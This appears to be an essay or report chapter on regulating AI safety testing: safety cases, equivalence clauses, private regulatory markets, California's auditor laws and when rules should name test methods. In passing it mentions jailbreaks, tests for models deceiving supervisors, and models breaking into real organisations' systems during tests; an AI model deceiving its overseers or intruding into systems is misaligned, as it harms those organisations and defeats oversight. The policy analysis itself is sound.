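In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias. They tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and discount the rest, even when they are honest and have plenty of time. Leveson would rather ask them to find out how the system could cause an accident. She also argues that there is little evidence on whether safety cases work.

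One reply is to make the search for failure part of the safety case. In eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, developers list reasons to doubt each claim and then try to remove them. If they find ten doubts and remove eight, they report eight out of ten. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby similarly ask developers to look for "defeaters" and record how they dealt with them. A published attack on a safeguard fits into such a list.

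This helps, but the developer still chooses which doubts to list. It can list trivial ones that are easy to remove, and an author who believes the model is safe may not think of a serious one. It would be better to pay a separate team to write the case against release. That team would have the opposite bias and a good reason to read the newest research on how safeguards fail.

Defenders can also say that other designs have the same problem, such as China's, where developers write their own question banks, and that a safety case at least puts the reasoning on paper, where a critic can find the gap. That is fair, but it answers Leveson only if the critic exists and can delay the release. She still seems to be right that evidence for safety cases is lacking. Countries that adopted them usually made many other changes after a disaster, so it is hard to say how many later accidents the cases themselves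 prevented.

### Proving that another method is as good

Equivalence clauses require less of a firm than a safety case does, because the firm only has to match a named method. Examples include the weak clause in China's earlier standard and the comparison that Australian builders can use.

For over fifty years, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has let employers apply for a permanent variance from a standard. The employer must prove, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that its workers will be as safe as under the standard. It must tell the workers about the application, and they can take part in a hearing. OSHA publishes its decision and the conditions in the Federal Register. After six months, the employer, the workers or OSHA can seek to change or revoke the variance.

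Companies that build tall chimneys have used this procedure since 1973. OSHA wrote its rules for builders who lift workers in a hoist tower, which is hard to fit to a tapering chimney. The companies instead raised workers inside the chimney in a cage on guide ropes, and OSHA accepted this with conditions.

Publication made the method easier for others to adopt, because they could read what OSHA had accepted and ask for the same terms. But each company still had to apply in its own name, and OSHA was granting similar variances to more chimney builders in the 2010s. OSHA would have done better to add the method to the rule as an accepted alternative after the second or third variance.

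For AI evaluations, the hardest part would be deciding what "as good" means. Suppose a regulator has 20 models, each with a different planted flaw. The test named in the rule finds 12 and a new test finds 15, but the new test misses three that the named test caught. A developer that switches to it would lose some protection. If the regulator allows no loss on any single flaw, hardly any new method will qualify. A more workable clause would accept a test that finds more flaws overall, provided the developer covers the most serious of the missed ones in some other way.

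The regulator also has to decide how much to publish. It could release the approval, its reasons and the kind of evidence that persuaded it, but share the test questions only with the teams that run the test, so that developers can't train their models on the questions.

### Private regulators that compete on method

Officials may lack the skill to judge a safety case or a claim of equivalence. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a way around this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In the later article, they want governments to set the outcomes and license private regulators to work out the methods. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and could switch. Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

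In the main example, which concerns biological weapons, the government announces that from a set date developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts grants a licence only if the company's work justifies high confidence that a model can't help non-state attackers make certain toxins, even under state-of-the-art attacks. Each company chooses its own tests, but the experts decide what counts as "high confidence" and can demand more as attacks improve.

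Another example shows how rival methods could coexist. Seven private regulators check whether facial recognition systems treat different groups fairly. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels of people. A country that distrusts the panels can license only the other six regulators. If a rule required one of these methods, the other two would probably never be seriously tested.

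Hadfield and Clark hope that the fees private regulators charge will attract investors and engineers to the business of checking AI. A regulator that turned a published method into a cheaper or faster test could win clients with it.

It is less clear that a private regulator would gain from a test that finds more dangers. In the proposal, regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they achieve the public goal, because every licence holder must meet the government's standard. Like power plants under the 1979 scrubber rule, they would gain nothing by exceeding it. Improving the tests' ability to find dangers would therefore depend heavily on the experts who set the licence conditions.

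### Which payments lead regulators to look harder

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government could use payments to make private regulators better at catching unsafe firms. Its game has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies as players, and the government sets the payments from outside the game.

Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection. In the main example, good detection costs 1 unit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. Without it, a regulator catches none. Companies see this choice before they act, and each can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its regulator has invested. Skipping safety work lets a company develop AI faster but risks a disaster. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

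The government can pay regulators in two ways. Under a bounty, a regulator gets the payment only when it catches an unsafe firm. Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, every regulator gets the payment but loses it if the government finds that the regulator missed an unsafe firm. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulators' profits are as follows.

| How the companies behave | Bounty, good detection | Bounty, no detection | Vigilant, good detection | Vigilant, no detection |
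|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row determines the result because, under the bounty, a regulator that invests in good detection scares its companies into behaving safely. It then has nobody to catch and loses what it spent. A bigger bounty doesn't help. Above about 1.67 units, good detection would be profitable if companies were always unsafe, but companies that respond to the regulator still leave it with nothing to collect. In the long run, no regulator invests, and companies behave as if there were no regulation.

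Vigilant incentives reverse this, because a regulator that deters unsafe behaviour keeps its payment. Good detection costs 1 unit extra, so any payment above that makes it worth investing in when companies respond to it. When Bova and colleagues let the players copy whoever was doing best, many of the regulators invested, but not all. Once companies are used to being safe, a regulator can save money by cutting back on detection (in the top row, it earns 1.2 instead of 0.2).

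So the way to get better detection is to pay regulators for deterrence and punish them for misses. But this depends on the government discovering the misses, which the model assumes. If the government discovers only a share *q* of them, a regulator without detection keeps an average of 1.2 × (1 − *q*), while one with good detection earns 0.2. Investing in detection is worthwhile only if *q* is above 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%. If the government discovers one miss in ten, the payment has to be more than 10 units, instead of 1.2, to make the investment worthwhile.

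A government might discover most of the fraud or car crash risks that private regulators miss. But if they miss the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, the government may find out only after a catastrophe, or never. It would have to run its own tests on some of the models that private regulators had passed, which takes much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. Bova and colleagues accept this, and describe the market as an addition to government monitoring.

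Bova and colleagues also compared the market of private regulators with a government that regulates companies directly and detects unsafe behaviour equally well. The government deterred more unsafe behaviour. The market did better overall only because it slowed companies less when the risk was low enough for speed to be worth it. That advantage should shrink when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, because they find that overregulation matters less in that case. The model is therefore a better argument for private regulators of ordinary AI products than for private regulators of the most dangerous AI models.

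### What California enacted

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Its companion, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires auditors to register.

| Feature | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | S.B. 813 | A.B. 1405 |
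|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety outcome? | The government | Nobody | Nobody |
| Must developers hire a verifier? | Yes | No | No, but anyone who sells a covered audit must register from 2029 |
| Who chooses the method? | The private regulator | The verifier proposes it when it applies | The auditor, within widely recognised standards where they exist |
| What do officials check? | Whether the regulator's clients achieve the outcome | Expertise, methods and independence | Registration details and complaints |
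| What can a bad verifier lose? | Its licence | Its designation | Its registration |

S.B. 813 follows the proposal most closely in its treatment of methods. An applicant must state which benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it wants to use, and the Government Operations Agency judges whether the applicant is qualified. The agency must also revise its criteria as technology and best practice change. A small company with a new way of testing for deception could apply based on that method, without waiting for a standards committee.

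Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its methods. The verifier may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, so rivals may learn only roughly what it does. Even a rough summary would show researchers which kinds of methods verifiers use and which they ignore.

But the law sets no level of safety that a model must reach, so a verifier decides both how to measure the risk and, in effect, how much risk is acceptable. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, an earlier version would have had a state commission set minimum standards based on California's legal requirements, and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond them. The commission and both sets of standards were later removed.

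The scheme is also voluntary, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office states in its press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. It takes effect in January 2027, but the agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. If someone later sues a developer for harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This gives developers a modest reason to hire a verifier. Illinois's S.B. 315, which requires outside scrutiny, may create more demand for verifiers.

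A.B. 1405 could limit the freedom S.B. 813 allows. It applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and from 2029 it requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. Until a standard exists for testing whether a model deceives its supervisors, an auditor can use the newest method. After that, the auditor must follow the standard, even if a better method appears the next month. A verifier may still use the better method in other assessments, since S.B. 813 doesn't require verifiers to do compliance audits.

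Two of A.B. 1405's reporting duties should help good methods. Auditors must explain the basis for any claim that their procedures are accurate, and each report must describe the audit's limits, including important gaps in the evidence or in the auditor's access. If the same gap appears in several reports, and the developers who receive those reports share them with others, researchers will know what to work on.

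### Would firms choose the most lenient verifier?

The obvious objection to any such market is that a developer will hire whoever is most likely to approve its system. This happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit rating agencies gave high grades to bad mortgage investments whose sellers were paying them. New Zealand's private building certifiers had a similar reason to be lenient with the builders of leaky homes.

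Hadfield and Clark point out that the law shielded the rating agencies from liability for their mistakes and that no government body formally supervised them. A licensing authority could watch five or ten private regulators more closely than it could watch a thousand companies. Rival regulators would also have a reason to expose one that cheated. But they accept that none of this works if the government lacks the money or the will to cancel a licence.

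Their answer is weaker for the most advanced models because few developers make them. With eight developers and four private regulators, each regulator has two clients on average, and losing one would cost it half its income. Hadfield and Clark themselves doubt that a market can work with only two or three companies to regulate. *Both eyes open* doesn't settle the matter, because its model matches companies with regulators rather than letting companies choose. Bova and colleagues do expect companies to pay more to a regulator they think will judge them favourably.

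The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants there. Ordinary auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a random half of the plants eligible for audit, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors working under these rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

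California has adopted only part of this. Under S.B. 813, a verifier can't accept a fee that depends on the result. A.B. 1405 bars auditors from checking their own work or discussing employment with the client during the audit. But the developer still picks the verifier and pays it directly, so a strict verifier can lose next year's contract without anyone breaking a rule.

Repeating the measurements is probably the part most worth copying. A second team could rerun a sample of each verifier's tests on the same model and make its own attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, and the agency could publish how often the verifier had missed something. Verifiers would then have a reason to adopt better methods before a rival or an official exposed what they had missed. The agency could probably make such checks a condition of designation when it writes its criteria. It would need access to the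 models, though, and S.B. 813 doesn't require developers to provide it.

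## Choosing how specific a requirement should be, and when

California's A.B. 1405 lets auditors choose their methods until a widely recognised standard exists, and then requires them to follow it. For every AI safety requirement, legislators must similarly decide how much detail to fix now and how much to leave until researchers know more.

### When detail pays for itself

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, the drafters do that work before anyone acts. With a "standard" (his word for an open duty, not a technical document), a regulator or judge does it afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, while open duties usually take more work for firms to interpret and officials to apply. Detailed rules are therefore worth writing when the same situation comes up often, because the drafters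 only have to do the work once.

If a detailed rule costs *R* more to write than an open duty and saves *s* each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper when the number of uses is above

*R* / *s*

Suppose a detailed rule costs an extra $2.5m to write and saves $100,000 in lawyers' and officials' time per model release. It pays for itself after 25 releases. Ten developers that each release four models a year would reach that number in under eight months. Three developers would take just over two years, and a rule that named a test might be out of date by then.

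A small number of developers isn't a decisive argument against detailed rules, provided that those developers release models often and the rule lasts. The same rule must also suit each release. For example, every release needs a safety report, and one format can serve for all of them. But if each new model needs a different approach to draw out its abilities, forty releases are closer to forty separate situations, and a rule about technique saves very little work.

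The formula also leaves out the harm from a bad rule. If the drafters require a weak test, all forty releases will be tested with it.

Kaplow adds that firms are more likely to comply with a rule when they can learn cheaply what it requires. This matters more for a small company that adapts someone else's model than for OpenAI, which can afford lawyers to interpret an open-ended duty.

He also distinguishes when a law's details are set from how complex the law is. China's 90% pass mark is crude because it is simple. The drafters could have set a separate mark for each of the 31 risks and still published them all in advance. Officials who enforce an open duty can be just as crude, for instance by approving any developer that has done some red-teaming.

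### Eight questions about each requirement

Schuett and colleagues offer a more detailed way to choose. They place each requirement on a scale from broad principle to specific rule at each of three levels: legislation, agency regulations, and voluntary standards. They use four questions to limit how specific the requirement should be, and four others to decide who should add the detail.

| What it decides | Question | How the answer matters |
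|---|---|---|
| How specific | How well do people understand the risk? | Detail is safer when experts can trace how the harm would happen |
| How specific | Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it? | Detail needs best practices that work across companies |
| How specific | How important is legal certainty? | The more it matters, the stronger the case for detail |
| How specific | Do firms' interests match the public's? | If not, the law needs either detail or close oversight |
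| Who adds detail | Who has the expertise and information? | People without them shouldn't write specific rules |
| Who adds detail | How often will the requirement change, and how hard is changing it? | Frequent changes call for a body that can act quickly |
| Who adds detail | Do that body's interests match the aim? | A committee that industry dominates may neglect harm to outsiders |
| Who adds detail | Can a higher body supervise it? | Legislators should be able to check the work or take it back |

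The question about firms' interests mostly shows that companies need oversight, and is less useful for choosing between rules and principles. Schuett and colleagues conclude that, for AI, it could favour either approach, since a careless company can exploit loopholes in a rule or interpret a principle to suit itself.

They apply the questions to nine practices from a list the UK government published before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. They call the framework coarse and are unsure of each practice's exact position, but some of the verdicts differ sharply.

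Requirements for **model evaluation and red-teaming** should stay abstract for now, even in voluntary standards. A law could mention both practices, describe their purpose and the kinds of ability to test for, involve independent outsiders, and make the results count in decisions about release, but it shouldn't prescribe the tests. The main reason is that elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do, may call for very different techniques from one model to the next. Companies also have more of the skilled people and know which techniques work on their own models. In a survey that Schuett and colleagues cite, 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading developers should test their models for dangerous abilities, but that agreement doesn't settle which tests to require.

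**Requirements to report information about models** should be quite specific. Governments know roughly which categories of information they need, and many developers already publish model cards (short documents describing a model). Companies also have commercial reasons to say little, so a vague requirement would probably produce vague reports.

Requirements to prevent misuse should stay abstract, because the best techniques are likely to change. To make models refuse harmful requests, developers relied heavily for several years on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Research from 2024 suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might work better. A rule that named the older method would have kept developers spending money on it. Schuett and colleagues would let standards bodies set an objective,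 such as a level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and leave the technique open.

### Principles first, rules later

"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends starting with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and closely supervising how developers meet them. A developer might have to submit a safety case before release. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, and independent testers would check both the models and whether companies follow their own policies. The paper also recommends that governments urgently build up their own expertise. As best practices emerge and regulators learn to judge them, the law should probably become more rule-based. The proposals would apply only to companies developing the most advanced models.

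Schuett and colleagues expect research to benefit when companies can decide how to comply, because they then have a reason to invest in new and more efficient methods. A rule that fixes the method removes that reason. The history of scrubbers only partly supports this view, since strict rules also led to plenty of invention, mostly to make compliance cheaper.

Regulation can also move from detailed rules towards principles. US nuclear regulators began this shift in the 1990s, after their rules had proved burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. But the first nuclear regulators knew more about the technology than industry did, because the US military had developed it, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than industry.

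The advice depends on seven assumptions:

1. People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still immature.
3. Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
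7. Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

If one of these is wrong, Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better.

### What has happened to the assumptions since 2024

The claim that developers are best placed to innovate looks right for safeguards. Anthropic built its classifiers against biological misuse, and some rivals followed. The claim looks weaker for evaluations. Epoch AI and METR, which don't develop frontier models, have produced some of the best-known tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both used tests from SecureBio. METR also came up with the idea of a safety framework. Developers still have a clear advantage wherever a method needs full access to a model's internals, but a regulator that wants a good biology test wouldn't have to wait for a developer to write one.

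There is much less evidence about regulators' ability to judge whether a developer's practices are good enough. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and the main duties in California and New York don't require officials to make that judgment. The Trump administration has held back some models, but *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for a federal law from the advocacy group ARI, describes the administration's criteria as unspecified, so outsiders can't tell whether officials judged the evidence well.

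Schuett and colleagues think judging a practice is much easier than specifying one. That is true of some flaws, such as a trial with only six volunteers, which an official can see is too small without knowing how to design a better one. It is less true when a developer claims that its testers elicited all of the model's capabilities. To check that, the official's team may have to repeat the elicitation, which takes most of the skill needed to write a good rule.

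The expectation that practices will mature has partly come true. The EU Code now lists elicitation techniques, and three leading developers reported using several of them in 2025. Procedures seem to be maturing, but individual tests keep having to be replaced because they stop being useful. If that continues, the later move towards rules may suit requirements such as recording how many attempts a tester made, but may never suit a fixed set of test questions.

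### A federal minimum that rises

ARI is less willing to wait. Under its plan, a developer would still write its own safety framework, choose its evaluations and explain why they are sufficient. But once developers had submitted their first frameworks, a federal regulator would set binding minimum standards for the frameworks and revise those standards on a fixed schedule. The plan covers companies that spend at least $100m a year on training and have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. It would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

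Each revision would draw on developers' commitments and research, independent safety research, government technical analysis, and federal examiners' findings inside the companies. This would give research a formal way to influence the law. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require similar protection from all developers in the next cycle. Under California's law, by contrast, a rival can ignore the safeguard as long as its own framework doesn't promise it.

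The developer that goes first has mixed incentives, though. Suppose it has built a monitoring system that costs $20m a year. If it intends to keep the system anyway, a higher minimum helps it by making its rivals pay for something similar. But if the system is an experiment that it might drop, showing it to the regulator could commit the company to that expense for years, so a careful lawyer would advise keeping quiet until the company was sure. Federal examiners inside the company would make it harder to keep quiet, which may be the strongest argument for including them.

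ARI would also allow technical requirements to be relaxed if research supported it, but no cycle could lower the public's margin of safety. This would prevent companies from quietly weakening their commitments. However, before the regulator retired an old test, someone would have to show that its replacement protects people at least as well. Where nobody can measure that, the safe choice for an official is to require both tests, and after several cycles developers could be running many tests that find very little.

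ARI leaves open how long a cycle would last and whether the standards would name particular tests, but it accepts that models could advance faster than the cycle allows for. It therefore wants quarterly reports on how far AI has automated developers' own research, and a power to halt dangerous activity for 72 hours while the government asks a court for a longer halt.

### The British case for leaving details out of the law

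The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) responded to a bill the British government was then drafting. It recommended that Parliament set principles and leave thresholds, evaluation metrics, model access and reporting formats to bodies that could change them more easily. It proposed starting from the voluntary promises companies made at the Seoul summit, but advised against simply copying them into law.

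The plan relies mainly on the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, for research. The institute would develop the science of evaluation, promote common tools internationally and support outside assessors. It would not become a regulator, because the Tony Blair Institute feared that companies would then stop trusting and cooperating with it. Developers would remain free to invent their own safety practices.

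The drawback of that separation is that the people who understood the tests best could report that a company had ignored them but couldn't penalise it. Ministers might hold the power to penalise until the government gave it to a regulator. The paper notes that companies in other sectors often ignored voluntary codes when nobody monitored or enforced them.

Under the British plan, the institute could therefore recommend a new evaluation within weeks, but developers might not follow the recommendation. Under ARI's American plan, the evaluation might wait for the next cycle, but the regulator could then make every covered developer match the protection it gives. The British plan would probably work better for a cheap test that developers already wanted, and the American plan for an expensive test they would rather avoid.

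The British paper also argued that current models posed only limited risks to security, so the government had time to get the details right. That view was reasonable in September 2024, but it is much less so now that Anthropic's models have broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The paper also isn't fully independent support for starting with principles. Its listed contributors include staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, as well as Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the chapter with Schuett, although contributors didn't necessarily endorse every point.

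### Signs that a rule can name a method

None of these proposals includes a test for when a method is good enough to write into a rule, but four signs would help a regulator decide.

**Outsiders can reproduce the results.** A team with no stake in the outcome should get roughly the same answer when it follows the published instructions on the same model. ARI's plan would produce useful evidence on this, because in its later phases two examiners would assess each developer in each area of risk, and the regulator would investigate any marked difference between their findings.

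Drafters need to know a test's error rates before they can sensibly decide what a rule should require when the test flags a model. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and five models in every 100 are dangerous. The test would flag four of the five dangerous models and about nine or ten of the 95 safe ones, so only about 30% of its warnings would be correct. A rule that banned every flagged model would mostly ban safe ones, but a rule that required further tests on flagged models could be very useful.

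Measuring those rates takes many test models. Even if the method finds every planted danger, researchers need to test it on 29 independent models, each with a danger planted in it, to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. Real dangers may also be harder to find than planted ones.

**The method still works on newer models.** A method that works well on one generation may fail on the next, so it should have passed the same checks on at least two generations, including models released after it was designed.

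**A required method should be one that developers can afford and finish in time.** The relevant cost is what the smallest company covered by the rule would pay per release, multiplied by its number of releases. A six-month trial is a poor condition for release if developers release a model every three months.

The table applies these signs to eliciting dangerous abilities and to a channel for outsiders to report ordinary software flaws. In March 2023, one such flaw briefly let some OpenAI users see other people's chat history.

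| Sign | Channel for reporting software flaws | Elicitation of dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can reproduce results | Mostly, since the company can repeat the reported steps | Rarely, since results depend on effort and inside knowledge |
| Known error rates | Partly, since a company can count false reports but not unreported flaws | No, since nobody knows how often testers miss an ability |
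| Stable across generations | Yes, since the same channel works whatever the model | Weak, since the best technique can differ between models |
| Affordable | Usually, since the company sets the rewards | Varies from cheap repeated questions to costly human trials |

A law could already specify the reporting channel in some detail. According to Schuett and colleagues, companies with established programmes protect people who report flaws in good faith, state which flaws they want to hear about and what they pay, and let those people publish their findings after a set number of days. A fixed delay wouldn't suit every weakness in a model, because a developer may not know how to fix a jailbreak, and publishing it could help attackers.

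Elicitation fails most of the checks, so a rule that prescribed a technique now would probably prescribe the wrong one. A regulator could still require every developer to report how its testers elicited the model's abilities. If outside teams then repeated the tests with more effort and found abilities the developer had missed, the regulator would have its first estimate of the tests' error rate.
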